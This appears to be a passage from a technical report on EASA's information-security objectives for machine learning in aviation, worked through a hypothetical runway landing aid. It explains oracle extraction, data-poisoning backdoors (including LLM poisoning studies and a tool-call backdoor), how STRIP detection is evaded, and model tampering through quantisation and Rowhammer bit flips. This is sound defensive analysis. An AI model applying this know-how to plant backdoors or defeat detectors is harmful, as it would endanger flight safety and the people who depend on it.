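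| IS-03 | Validate and verify that the controls are effective | Test them against the threat concerned during development | Analysis, security-oriented robustness testing and reviews |

IS-01 applies to each system "and its data sets", so a PISRA should cover training images on an office computer. The product rules left this to interpretation.

The means of compliance for IS-01 do not mention an altered model file, so an applicant who treated EASA's three kinds of attack as a complete list would miss that threat. Applicants can still identify it through the ordinary security process, and a digital signature protects a model file much as it protects other software.

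For IS-02, the applicant might link each threat to one or more controls. It could guard against altered images by restricting access to the image store, recording a hash of every image and having a second person check a sample of the labels. Some of these controls also support learning assurance, which already calls for traceability and correct labels. The overlap saves work, but the applicant still has to assess whether each control would withstand a deliberate attack. For example, a hash does not help if the attacker can also replace the recorded value.

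For IS-03, EASA allows developers to test the controls at any suitable verification step. Its two examples are STRIP, a technique for checking robustness against poisoning, and the adversarial test cases in learning assurance. It gives no example for oracle attacks.

### What EASA takes from ENISA

EASA relies heavily for its account of threats on a December 2021 report about securing machine-learning algorithms from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The concept paper adopts ENISA's definitions and uses its threats in a diagram of the model's life cycle. EASA refers applicants to ENISA's list of threats for IS-01 and ORG-02, and to ENISA's list of security controls specific to machine learning for IS-02.

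Because EASA shares ENISA's definitions, an aircraft manufacturer, a software supplier and a security tester can use the same word for the same attack, and EASA does not have to maintain its own catalogue. But the lists do not show how severe an attack would be for a particular aircraft or which controls would reduce the risk enough. EASA says only that some of the controls "appear to be in line" with its learning assurance objectives. It also expects the threats to change as attacks develop and to differ between applications.

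### From Issue 1 to the final Issue 2

The security section of Issue 1 does not refer to ENISA's report, which came out the same month. EASA made the largest changes in the draft of Issue 2 and filled some of the remaining gaps in the final version.

| | Issue 1, 2021 | Draft Issue 2, 2023 | Final Issue 2, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security objectives | IS-01, IS-02 | IS-01 to IS-03 | IS-01 to IS-03 |
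| Attacks listed under the objectives | Poisoning, adversarial inputs | Evasion, oracle | Evasion, poisoning, oracle |
| Guidance on verifying controls | General statement only | Objective without means of compliance | Objective with two examples |
| ORG-02 | Safety data from service | Assess security risks | Continuously assess security risks |
| Levelling by SAL | No | Yes | Yes |

The most important addition is IS-03, which covers verification of effectiveness. EASA had already described this verification as a key part of the process in Issue 1 but set no objective for it. An applicant could satisfy IS-01 and IS-02 with only a list of threats and a plan for dealing with them.

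In the draft, EASA mentioned poisoning only as a matter for the organisation. In the final version, it restored poisoning to IS-01 and kept it under ORG-02. The change matters when one company trains the model and another applies for certification, because the applicant should assess poisoning as a risk to its own product even if the supplier has a good security management system.

Other changes weakened the text. In Issue 1, EASA wrote that applicants "should" address the listed attacks, and it required them to send it their list of scenarios as soon as practical. In Issue 2, EASA changed "should" to "could" and dropped the request for the list. Applicants can still discuss the scenarios through the general process for certification plans, but the earlier wording made it harder to leave that discussion until the end.

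Issue 1 described adversarial inputs as ones that look genuine to a person but cause errors, whereas Issue 2 refers to small disturbances that cause large changes in the output. A conspicuous board beside the runway might look harmless to a pilot and still mislead the network, so it fits Issue 1's description better.

### Oracle attacks

In an oracle attack, someone gives a model carefully chosen inputs and observes the outputs to learn how it works. A competitor could use this to copy the model. In the final Issue 2, EASA added a warning that the risk goes beyond this loss of intellectual property, because attackers can use what they learn to design more harmful attacks, such as evasion, poisoning and model extraction (reconstructing the model).

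An attacker can work out the weights and bias of the single neuron described earlier from its outputs. The neuron calculates y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). Suppose the inputs (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) give outputs of 2, 3 and 3. Between the first two queries only x₁ changes, and it rises by 1, so w₁ is 3 − 2 = 1. Comparing the first and third queries in the same way gives w₂ = 1. The first output is 2, so b must be 0.

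A large network has too many weights for such simple subtraction. An attacker can instead collect many images with the network's outputs, train an imitation on them, and test attacks on it in private. The attacker can also change one colour value in an image at a time and measure how far the estimated runway position moves. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, so the scan would take about 22 hours at ten images per second. The results would show which parts of the scene affect the estimate most and therefore where a disturbance might work best.

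Someone with a second-hand unit could run that scan on a workbench, though not during an approach. The operator of an online service can limit queries or block a suspicious user, but an equipment maker loses that control when it sells the unit. The maker may also use the same model in a simulator or a demonstration program, where a failure has no safety effect and security may be weaker.

When scoring an evasion attack, it is therefore safer for assessors to assume that a capable attacker already has a copy of the model. If they assume that the attacker knows nothing about it, they may rate the preparation as very difficult, but one successful oracle attack would invalidate that rating for every aircraft with the same model. Under the safer assumption, the applicant can still protect the model file, but the case for safe operation doesn't depend on keeping the model secret.

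Other objectives can make an oracle attack easier. For example, EASA wants systems to be able to indicate the level of confidence in an output, which helps people decide whether to rely on it. An attacker who can read the confidence value can tell whether each attempt is getting closer to success. Designers could show pilots only a simple warning and keep the exact value in protected maintenance records.

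### The organisation's part

Under ORG-02, an organisation should continuously assess the security risks in the design, production and operation of a machine-learning application. EASA introduced the objective to prepare companies for Part-IS.

EASA suggests two kinds of threat scenario. The first is unauthorised alteration of the training, validation or test data. If someone alters the training and test sets in the same way, the model may learn the wrong answer and still pass, because the test compares its output with the same wrong answer. An organisation can reduce this risk by having different people control the two sets on separate computers.

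The second is denial of service, in which an attacker stops the system from working. The attacker might send data in a format the model cannot handle, or use a sponge example, an input designed to slow the model's calculations. Many image networks perform nearly the same number of operations for every image, so their developers can set a reliable time limit. The risk is greater in software whose workload depends on the scene. For example, the landing aid's tracking function could slow down if an image appeared to contain hundreds of runways. EASA lists denial of service only under ORG-02, but it would fit better under IS-01 because it is an attack on the product in use. An applicant should therefore include it in the PISRA.

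The guidance on data quality has a related weakness. EASA's training data requirements cover corruption in general and refer readers to the organisational provisions for specific objectives on deliberate alteration. Those provisions name poisoning as a scenario the organisation "could" consider, but set no specific objective for the data. Developers must therefore decide for themselves how to turn the company's risk assessment into requirements for the image store.

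Two other provisions support ORG-02. Organisations should have a process for suppliers, users and other third parties to report vulnerabilities, and should train staff appropriately, including in information security. A pilot who notices that the landing aid repeatedly misplaces one runway may be the first person to see the effect of an attack, but the pilot's report is useful only if someone recognises that the cause could be a security problem as well as an ordinary fault.

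### What scales and what always applies

EASA adjusts most of its objectives according to the system's AI level and the assurance level (DAL) of the item that contains the model. Depending on the DAL, the applicant should satisfy an objective with independence or without it, or may decide whether to satisfy it. The three security objectives appear to apply at every DAL from A to D.

Section D.3 adds a second scale for fields where security measures have a SAL, such as aircraft certification. Its three levels are satisfying the objective with independence, satisfying it, and negotiating with the authority. EASA attaches a note about this scale to IS-02 and IS-03 but not to IS-01, and its table appears to leave IS-02 and IS-03 open to negotiation at SAL 1. ORG-02 has no levels in either scale.

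Requiring IS-01 everywhere makes sense because the SAL depends on the worst effect of an attack, which the applicant does not know until it has identified the risks.

EASA will initially accept machine learning only at levels C and D, so the first approved systems will usually have effects no worse than major and a minimum SAL of 1 or 2. If false guidance from the landing aid had a major effect, the applicant would have to meet all three objectives. If the effect were only minor, the applicant would still have to identify the attacks but could probably negotiate how far to mitigate them and test the controls.

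Negotiation saves effort on less critical systems, but it can give the authority less evidence from early projects. EASA says it will revisit its limit on critical applications when it has more experience. If applicants have not tested their defences against attack, that experience will mostly concern performance in normal operation.

### No proven protection

EASA acknowledges that no commonly recognised measure has proved effective against attacks on machine learning in all cases. It therefore expects that the protection of a machine-learning system may weaken faster than that of standard aviation technology. The agency had expressed a similar concern two years earlier, in Issue 1.

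The concern is reasonable because specialists can rarely estimate how much computing power an attacker would need to defeat a neural network's defences. They can often make such an estimate for forging conventional digital signatures, which they have studied for decades. A neural network defence that stops every known attack may fail against the next one, and an attacker with a copy of the system can keep trying in private.

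Repairs may also be slow. Even a small patch to ordinary software can require a lot of re-verification. If the landing aid's developers add new images and retrain the network, almost every weight may change, and they would have to repeat much of the W-shaped process. EASA expects that authorities may need new criteria to classify such changes. The manufacturer could need months to update the product while attacks develop quickly.

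EASA concludes that designers should aim for systems that are resilient and can fail "safely and securely" under unforeseen attacks. Its security section does not explain how failing safely differs from failing securely. For the landing aid, failing safely could mean removing doubtful guidance while the pilot can still see the runway. Failing securely could mean that the attacker gains nothing further from the failure, so a restart, for example, should not turn off the input checks or load an older, vulnerable model.

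Some of EASA's other objectives are also useful for security. Designers should enable the system to check whether its inputs are within the design domain and whether its outputs and confidence are within set limits. Under the separate heading of safety risk mitigation, EASA suggests monitoring the model's output, shutting the function down when necessary and reverting to a conventional backup.

EASA allows safety risk mitigation to compensate only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, not for missing evidence on information security. An applicant therefore cannot leave IS-02 incomplete and point to a monitor installed for other reasons. To claim credit for the monitor, the applicant should identify it as a security control under IS-02 and test it under IS-03 against an attacker who knows it is there.

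That test can produce a different result from an ordinary safety test. A monitor may detect 99% of accidental errors because they usually come with blurred or unfamiliar images. An attacker can search for a clear, familiar-looking image that causes a wrong answer with high confidence, and the monitor may miss it every time. A second neural network may not help either. EASA says that items meant to be independent should have uncorrelated errors, but two networks trained on the same altered images could make the same mistake.

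### What an applicant could show

For each objective, the next table lists evidence that the makers of the landing aid could prepare and the main question that EASA leaves open.

| Objective | Possible evidence | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| IS-01 | Threat scenarios for images, model and camera, each with a severity and difficulty | How to score the difficulty of attacks on a model |
| IS-02 | A record linking each scenario to its controls and the remaining risk | Which combination of controls is enough |
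| IS-03 | Results of attacks on the system with the controls active | How many attacks to try, and what success rate is acceptable |
| ORG-02 | Access records, incident procedures and regular reviews of new research | How often to review the risks |
| Failing safely and securely | Tests in which the defence fails and the pilot continues without guidance | Whether this is a separate requirement, since it has no objective number |

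Setting a pass mark for IS-03 is the most difficult problem. If testers make 300 independent attempts to fool the network and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that attempts of the same kind succeed less than about 1% of the time. This is useful evidence if the attempts resemble a real attacker's, but it gives no success rate for a new method. Even a 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can practise in advance and use only the image that worked.

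The applicant could make the result more convincing by giving the testers full access to the model, recording how much time and computing power they used, and including testers who did not develop the defence. It could also report the weakest result for each type of attack instead of an average. IS-03 does not explicitly require any of this, although refutation under DO-356A provides a basis for it.

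EASA refers to the certification specifications for the acceptable level of risk. Those specifications and AMC 20-42 relate acceptable risk to severity and difficulty, but they give no method for converting a network's failure rate under attack into a difficulty score. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about the same results. EASA expected research and industry standards, including work by the committees behind DO-326A, to help complete its means of compliance.

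Until such standards are available, an applicant's safest course is to agree on the details with EASA before testing begins. The Plan for Security Aspects of Certification could list the attack scenarios, the testers' knowledge and equipment, the results that would count as failure, and the events that would trigger a new assessment. Otherwise, EASA may consider the attacks too weak after the tests are complete, when changing the network means repeating most of the work.

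## Data poisoning and the training environment

The simplest form of poisoning is also the easiest to notice. If an attacker marks the runway corners at random wrong positions in a fifth of the landing aid's training images, the network will probably become worse at finding every runway. The developers would see the extra errors in ordinary tests and look for the cause.

A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. An attacker could add a white panel beside the runway in some training images and mark the runway corners in those images in the wrong place. The model would then learn to locate runways correctly except when the panel is present.

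### What a backdoor has to achieve

Let x be an ordinary image, u(x) the runway's true position in it, and t(x) the same image with the trigger added. If the attacker wants to shift the runway by an amount d, the trained network h has to meet two conditions:

h(x) ≈ u(x) for ordinary images

h(t(x)) ≈ u(x) + d for images with the trigger

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes the same goal for classifiers, which sort images into categories. For these, the second condition is that the classifier gives every image containing the trigger a single label the attacker has chosen, whatever else the image shows.

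An ordinary accuracy test measures only whether the network performs well on clean images, which the attacker also wants. The test is even more misleading if the attacker altered the images before the developers divided them into training and test sets. If 1% of the collection is poisoned and the developers set aside 10,000 images for testing, about 100 of these will contain the trigger and false position labels. A backdoored network that reproduces the false labels is scored as correct on those images, while a network without the backdoor loses about one percentage point for giving the true positions.

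### How few altered examples are enough

Early poisoning attacks aimed to degrade a model's overall performance. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) cites work by Biggio and colleagues, who used crafted training points to raise the error rate of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022) dates that work to 2012 and the first backdoor in a deep neural network to 2017. The 2017 experiment, BadNets, used a small square in the corner of images of handwritten digits as the trigger. Gao and colleagues report that the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time without harming normal performance.

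In one repeat of a data poisoning attack, researchers added a nine-pixel square to 600 of 50,000 training images of digits and relabelled those images as sevens. The resulting network classified 99.86% of digits with the square as sevens. It classified 98.86% of ordinary digits correctly, slightly more than the 98.62% for a network trained on the unaltered data.

Khan and Abusaqer compared the two kinds of poisoning on 8,000 training images and 2,000 clean test images. They used three simple classifiers, none of them a neural network. The table gives their results for handwritten digits with 20% of the training images poisoned.

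| Classifier | Accuracy lost to random wrong labels | Accuracy lost to a backdoor | Triggered images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.05 points | 0.25 points | 98.84% |
| Linear support vector machine | 4.95 points | 1.15 points | 99.56% |
| Random forest | 0.75 points | 0.50 points | 100% |

The random forest resisted wrong labels best but was also the easiest to backdoor, so tolerance of labelling mistakes is a poor guide to resistance to sabotage. Even with 5% of the images poisoned, every backdoor in the study succeeded at least 96.7% of the time.

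A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether more clean training data weakens a poisoning attack (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added to each training set 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents. When there were 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

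The same team found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered most when they trained finished models further, even as they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But the number required varies with the task. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to make a model with four billion weights secretly call a software tool. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

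These results carry over only partly to a small vision network. The traffic-sign network used by Gao and colleagues had about 277,000 weights, roughly 1/2,000 as many as the smallest model in the language study. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, so a small network may need more poisoned examples. The image experiments also don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned images matters. In Khan and Abusaqer's study, for example, 5% always meant 400 images.

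Other image experiments give a rough range for the share:

- *RPP* (2026) reports success above 95% with 0.3% of the data poisoned, in collections where some categories had far fewer images than others.
- *CIS-BA* (2025) found that success against an object detector levelled off once the share exceeded 0.9%, while normal detection stayed stable. The trigger was an ordinary scene, a person holding an umbrella overhead.
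- *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that image triggers that did poorly at 1% worked reliably at about 5%, in a model that handles both images and text.

In a collection of 100,000 runway images, these shares would equal 300 to 5,000 altered images. If the number of altered images matters more than their share, collecting another 100,000 clean images would give little protection.

In theory, a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved this for linear models and a common type of neural network, under certain conditions, in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. One condition is that the poisoned example must be long enough, where length is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If a linear classifier has n clean training examples of length at most R, the poisoned one must be longer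 than nτR, where τ limits how closely it lines up with any clean example. For 10,000 images of the landing aid's size, τ can be about 0.006, so the poisoned image would have to be more than 60 times as long as any clean one. No valid image of a daylight scene could be nearly that long, because colour values cannot exceed 255.

That figure is a worst-case guarantee. Far weaker examples succeeded in tests on standard datasets, including two of images. Peinemann and colleagues did not study how easily a defender could spot them. There are signs that attackers must compromise, since *RPP* found that every attack it tested struggled when both the trigger and the number of poisoned images were small.

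### Evidence from aircraft and vehicles

Poisoning experiments on aviation systems appear scarce. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), a review, describes backdoors in networks that classify satellite and aerial images, and one in a system that distributes computing work for a group of drones. Research on road vehicles is more advanced. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) lists backdoor tests on camera images and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but finds few other kinds of poisoning attacks on vehicles.

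In one road experiment in the 2022 review, a sticker on a stop sign made a backdoored network classify the sign as a 100 km/h speed limit. A similar physical trigger beside a runway would have to work over a much greater range of distances. If the landing aid's 512-pixel image spanned 40 degrees, a panel three metres wide would cover about two pixels at one kilometre and nine at 250 metres. The attack might therefore take effect only late in the approach, when the pilot has less time to react but a better view of the runway.

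### How STRIP works

Under IS-03, EASA suggests checking for poisoning with STRIP (strong intentional perturbation). The method makes several copies of an input, blends each with a different clean image and runs the network on every blend. Blending makes an ordinary image harder to recognise, but a strong trigger still dominates, so the network keeps giving the attacker's label.

The method measures the network's uncertainty as entropy. If the network gives category i a probability of yₙᵢ for blend n, the entropy of an input over N blends is:

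H = (1/N) Σₙ (−Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ)

The next table is an invented example with four blends. The input is a picture of a ship, first without a trigger and then with one that makes the network output "horse".

| Blended with | Without the trigger | Entropy | With the trigger | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Ship 0.5, cat 0.5 | 1.00 | Horse 0.99, cat 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Truck | Truck 0.9, ship 0.1 | 0.47 | Horse 0.99, truck 0.01 | 0.08 |
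| Dog | Ship 0.5, dog 0.25, cat 0.25 | 1.50 | Horse 0.99, dog 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Frog | Ship 0.8, frog 0.2 | 0.72 | Horse 0.99, frog 0.01 | 0.08 |
| **Average** | | **0.92** | | **0.08** |

The formula measures how uncertain the network's prediction is for each blend. A network that gave four different answers with complete confidence would also score zero, so the method depends on blending to make predictions less certain.

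Defenders set the alarm threshold using only clean images. In one experiment by Gao and colleagues on small colour photographs, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold should be near 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27. Gao and colleagues used 0.28, which would flag the triggered picture above and pass the clean one.

With the false alarm rate set at 1%, STRIP missed no triggered images in four of the five main tests, which used 2,000 triggered images each. It missed 1.85% in the fifth, on handwritten digits with the square trigger. The paper's overall figure of less than 1% therefore does not hold in every test. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs and took about 6 milliseconds to process, compared with 4.6 milliseconds for the network's normal calculation.

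At a false alarm rate of 1%, a camera that supplies ten images a second in flight would trigger a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Designers would therefore have to make the system combine results from several images before it removes the guidance.

STRIP is also poorly suited to the landing aid's runway-geometry network, because STRIP calculates entropy from category probabilities and that network outputs only coordinates. Designers could instead measure how much the coordinates vary between blends, but a backdoor that shifts each runway by a fixed amount from its true position would not produce the fixed output that STRIP detects.

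### Attacks that defeat STRIP

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP does not reliably detect triggers that work only on certain image categories. They also tried to evade their own method by adding blended, triggered images with random labels to the training data. This made the entropies of clean and triggered inputs similar, but clean images then had abnormally high entropy, which revealed the backdoor.

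A later attack, described in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), removed that clue by adding terms to the training loss that penalise any change from the original entropies. Clean and triggered inputs then had almost the same entropy distribution, and no threshold could separate them. The attack requires control over how the network is retrained, which someone who can only slip images into the training data would not have.

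*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports another failure, in which STRIP flagged none of 20 triggered images. This result is weaker evidence about poisoning because the test was small and the backdoor came from changing the network's structure.

### Checking a model before it enters service

EASA suggests using STRIP before a model enters service, although it was designed to screen inputs while a model is in use. STRIP can reveal a backdoor only if one of the inputs contains the trigger. The usual threshold is set to flag about 1% of clean inputs, so if developers run STRIP on 10,000 clean test images, it will flag about 100 of them whether or not the network has a backdoor.

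The developers could plant a backdoor in a test copy of the network and check whether their controls detect it. The result would be useful evidence for IS-03, but only about triggers they had thought of.

Methods that examine the training data or the model fit the purpose better. Gao and colleagues assumed a customer who receives a finished model and never sees the poisoned images, whereas the makers of the landing aid hold their own training data. They could use activation clustering, which compares how the network's internal neurons respond to training images that share a label. The network tends to assign that label to poisoned images for a different reason, so its responses to them form a separate group. Another method, Neural Cleanse, looks for an unusually small change that would make the network assign the same label to every input, but it works less well against large triggers. Developers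 would have to adapt both methods to a network that outputs positions rather than labels.

Developers can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that further training on a small amount of trusted data greatly weakened backdoors, even when the defender did not know how the attacker had planted them. Souly and colleagues saw a similar but slow decline in language models. The developers would still need images that they could be sure nobody had altered.

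### Data-management objectives as security controls

EASA wrote its data-management objectives mainly to ensure good data, but some would also hinder an attacker. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how well each objective would protect against deliberate poisoning.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Value against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| DA-04 | Set requirements for data origin, labels, traceability and protection from corruption | High, if the protection is designed to withstand an attacker |
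| DM-01 | Identify sources and collect data that match the operating conditions | Moderate: identifies the supplier of suspicious data |
| DM-02 | Ensure that labels meet the requirements | High against false labels, if independent people check them |
| DM-03, DM-04 | Define and document cleaning and preparation | Low: removing unusual images may remove crude poison |
| DM-05 | Document how raw data become input features | Very low, and not relevant to the landing aid |
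| DM-06 | Separate the training, validation and test sets | High only if the test data have a separate origin |
| DM-07 | Verify completeness, representativeness, accuracy, traceability and independence | Mixed: coverage checks address accidental gaps, traceability helps an investigation |

EASA asks that the test set share no data point with the training and validation sets. Splitting a single poisoned collection would meet this objective, so it does not work as a security control. EASA also says applicants could accept some overlap between the sets for less critical applications. The first projects, which are limited to levels C and D, may ask for this relaxation.

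Label checks have a similar weakness if reviewers examine only a sample. Suppose 250 of 100,000 images have false labels and a reviewer checks 500 at random. The chance of finding at least one false label is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)⁵⁰⁰, or about 71%. But the reviewer should expect to find only one or two, and would probably correct them as ordinary mistakes. Reviewers therefore need a rule for when to treat false labels as a possible attack, such as when several come from one person or involve similar objects.

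Some poisoning attacks do not require false labels. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* describes poisoned images whose labels a reviewer would accept. Only checking the images themselves, or who could change them, would help against these attacks.

Other proposals for certifying airborne machine learning also emphasize accidents. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) propose automated checks for data integrity, unusual images and drift (gradual change in the data). They applied their approach to a system that identifies vehicles from reconnaissance aircraft, but left adversarial scenarios out of its robustness tests. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) appeared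 a month before EASA's final Issue 2. In it, a subcommittee wrote that existing guidance gave no protection against data poisoning, and called for standards to protect the environment in which developers train a model.

### Scenario A: altered images in the landing aid

EASA's example already includes several defences against scenario A, in which someone alters the images or corner markings before training. The company stores the images on its own computers with cryptographic checksums, and several people mark and check the corners independently. A separate group prepares the test set, which the developers cannot access during development.

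Checksums do not expose false markings by a dishonest labeller, because those markings enter the archive as genuine data. Runway images allow a strong check that many other kinds of image do not. Surveyors have measured where the runway corners are, so developers who recorded the aircraft's position and attitude can calculate where each corner should appear in the image. With the 40-degree view assumed earlier, an error of one degree would move a corner by about 13 pixels, which the calculation should reveal. A program could check every image this way, so developers would not have to rely on sampling. Smaller shifts might be hard to distinguish from errors in the recorded position.

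An attacker may not need a white panel either, because the appearance of one runway can serve as the trigger. EASA's example divides the images so that developers also test the network on runways that are not in the training set. This tests general performance well but misses sabotage aimed at a runway that appears only in the training set. The independent group should therefore include new landing approaches to the training runways in its tests. It should also report results for each runway separately, because an average over a hundred runways can still look excellent when the results for one are wrong.

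The training program is the weakest point. EASA's example allows training on rented computers and addresses the risk by protecting the data and verifying the trained network's output, with little reliance on the training process. That works for most accidental faults. But an intruder who alters the program could add the trigger to images as the program reads them, leaving every stored file and checksum intact. The finished network would then pass tests on clean images, as the first backdoor condition requires. The company could repeat the training on separately controlled computers and compare the two networks, but small differences are normal, and a trigger that nobody tests would remain hidden.

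Under DO-356A, an assessor would score scenario A mainly on access. The technical work is modest, and collecting and labelling images may take months, which gives an insider a long window of opportunity. If the images, the test set and the training computers were controlled separately, an attacker would have to compromise more than one of them. This would be difficult for a lone outsider, but perhaps not for an employee with broad access.

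The applicant can also limit the effect with a conventional check that was not trained on the images. The check could compare the satellite positions that the landing aid receives with the surveyed location of the runway. In the earlier example, false guidance put the aircraft 17 metres too low at one kilometre, a difference that satellite positioning might well detect. At 300 metres the two paths differ by only about 5 metres, so the check would have to raise the alarm early in the descent.

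## Tampering with the trained model

An attacker who cannot reach the training images may still be able to alter the finished model, sometimes by changing very little. A network that outputs coordinates usually adds a constant to each one in its last step. Changing the four constants for the vertical positions of the runway corners by the equivalent of 13 pixels would shift every runway the landing aid detects by about one degree.

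Developers would notice this shift in any test on ordinary images, so the attack would work only if carried out after the last test. A manufacturer therefore has to ensure that the model running in the aircraft is the one its developers tested.

### From training to the aircraft

EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024), the second joint study with Daedalean, explains why the aircraft is unlikely to run the model exactly as trained. Training computers have powerful graphics processors and flexible software, whereas the aircraft needs hardware that meets certification rules and gives every answer on time. Developers therefore transform the model in several steps. The table gives an example of tampering at each step and the main controls against it.

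| Step | Possible tampering | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Export to a neutral format | Change weights or add operations | Configuration control (CM-01), validation of the conversion (IMP-04) |
| Compression | Change a scaling factor, remove important weights | Assessment of the effect on behaviour (LM-06, IMP-04) |
| Conversion to code | Add a branch that reacts to a pattern | DO-178C reviews, traceability and coverage |
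| Compilation | Use an altered compiler | DO-178C tests on the target computer, DO-330 where necessary |
| Packaging | Substitute another model file | DO-178C configuration control, protection of the signing key |
| Loading | Install an altered package | Signature check required by the DO-326A assessment, EASA's guidance on field loading |
| Execution | Change bits in memory | Repeated integrity checks, error-correcting memory, partitioning |

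Developers often export the model in a format such as ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which does not depend on either computer. EASA warns that the two computers may still carry out the same operation differently, for example because their software handles unusual cases in different ways. Engineers expect such discrepancies, so they may mistake a small deliberate change for an effect of the conversion.

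Compression often includes quantisation, which replaces each weight x with a whole number:

Q(x) = round(x / s) − z

Here s is a scaling factor, and z is a correction that equals zero when the range is symmetric. For weights between −1 and 1 stored in 8 bits, s is 2/255, or about 0.0078, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 64. The processor later multiplies the stored number by s to recover an approximate weight. Many weights can share one scaling factor, so an attacker could double them all by doubling that one number.

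An altered conversion tool could add a branch to the code that shifts the detected position of the runway whenever a certain pattern appears. Structural coverage analysis would reveal the branch, because ordinary tests would not run it. But DO-178C does not require that analysis at level D, and at any level the analysis would miss a change hidden in the weights, because such a change adds no branch.

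### Compromised conversion tools

Developers have to qualify a tool under DO-330 if they rely on its output without verifying it. The strictest requirements apply when the output becomes part of the airborne software. EASA thinks the training environment could fall into this category but may be impossible to qualify. TensorFlow, a widely used training library, had more than 9,500 source files in C++ alone in April 2021, and such libraries typically run on graphics processors with proprietary drivers.

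EASA suggests relying on these tools as little as possible and verifying the converted model on the flight hardware. The tests then measure the combined effect of any errors in export, compression and compilation. Testing may be slow because the flight hardware is not designed to process large collections of images. A compromised converter could also insert a backdoor much like one planted through training data, and tests on ordinary images would miss it.

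Comparing the files themselves avoids having to choose the right images. Where a conversion is reversible, EASA suggests converting the model back and checking that it matches the original. This comparison can cover every weight, but it cannot be exact after quantisation because rounding discards information. In that case, developers could have a second, independently written program recalculate every rounded weight. An attacker would then have to compromise both programs or alter the trained model before either program read it.

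### What a digital signature proves

To sign a model file, the manufacturer calculates its hash and uses a private key to produce a signature for that hash. Before installation, the loader recalculates the hash and checks it against the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one bit of the file has changed.

A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it, but not that the model was sound when it was signed. A model can have a valid signature even if it was trained on poisoned images or a compromised converter altered it before signing.

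Configuration control can close part of this gap. The testers record the hash of the model they verified, and the staff who hold the signing key sign only a file with that hash. Otherwise, someone could replace the file between the last test and the signing, and the replacement would pass every later check.

The signature check at loading also doesn't detect later changes. The system can repeat the hash calculation at every start-up to detect a file altered in storage. EASA's landing aid already has functions that test components at power-up and continuously monitor the system's health, so designers could add the checks to those functions.

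Weights are easier to check than most data in memory because they should never change in flight. Suppose the network has ten million 8-bit weights and the processor can hash 50 million bytes a second. If the processor spent a tenth of its time hashing, it could check every weight every two seconds. At ten images a second, an altered model could process about 20 images before the check found the change.

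All these checks help only if the program uses the model. The Aerospace Industries Association describes an attack called model bypassing, in which someone creates conditions that keep the system from running the model. The surrounding program therefore needs as much protection as the weights.

### How much one bit can change

Some attacks alter weights in memory while the model is running. Their effect depends on how the computer stores numbers. A common 16-bit format has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. If the exponent bits represent e and the fraction bits f, a positive number normally has the value:

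2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, e is 14, or 01110 in binary, and f is 0. The table shows the effect of changing one bit.

| Bit changed | Result | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | f = 1 | 0.5005 |
| Last exponent bit | e = 01111, or 15 | 1 |
| First exponent bit | e = 11110, or 30 | 32,768 |

If both weights of the single neuron described earlier are 0.5 and its constant is zero, the inputs (1, 1) give an output of 1. Changing the first exponent bit of one weight raises the output to about 32,768. This number can outweigh every other value in later calculations, so the network's answer may have little to do with the image.

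A quantised weight cannot grow this much. In the 8-bit example, the computer stores 0.5 as 64, or 01000000. The first bit stands for −128, so changing it gives −64, which represents a weight of −0.5. Attackers therefore look for weights where a limited change does the most damage. They can estimate the increase in the network's error L from its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with each weight:

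ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂w) × Δw

### Bit-flip attacks since 2019

Rakin, He and Fan used this kind of search in their 2019 bit-flip attack. They changed 13 of the 93 million bits in a quantised image classifier and reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Changing 100 bits at random reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Changing chosen bits in real memory is harder. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits change. *DeepHammer* (2020) describes an attacker who scans the memory for cells that can change, searches the model for bits that could occupy those cells and would do harm if changed, and then hammers the rows around them.

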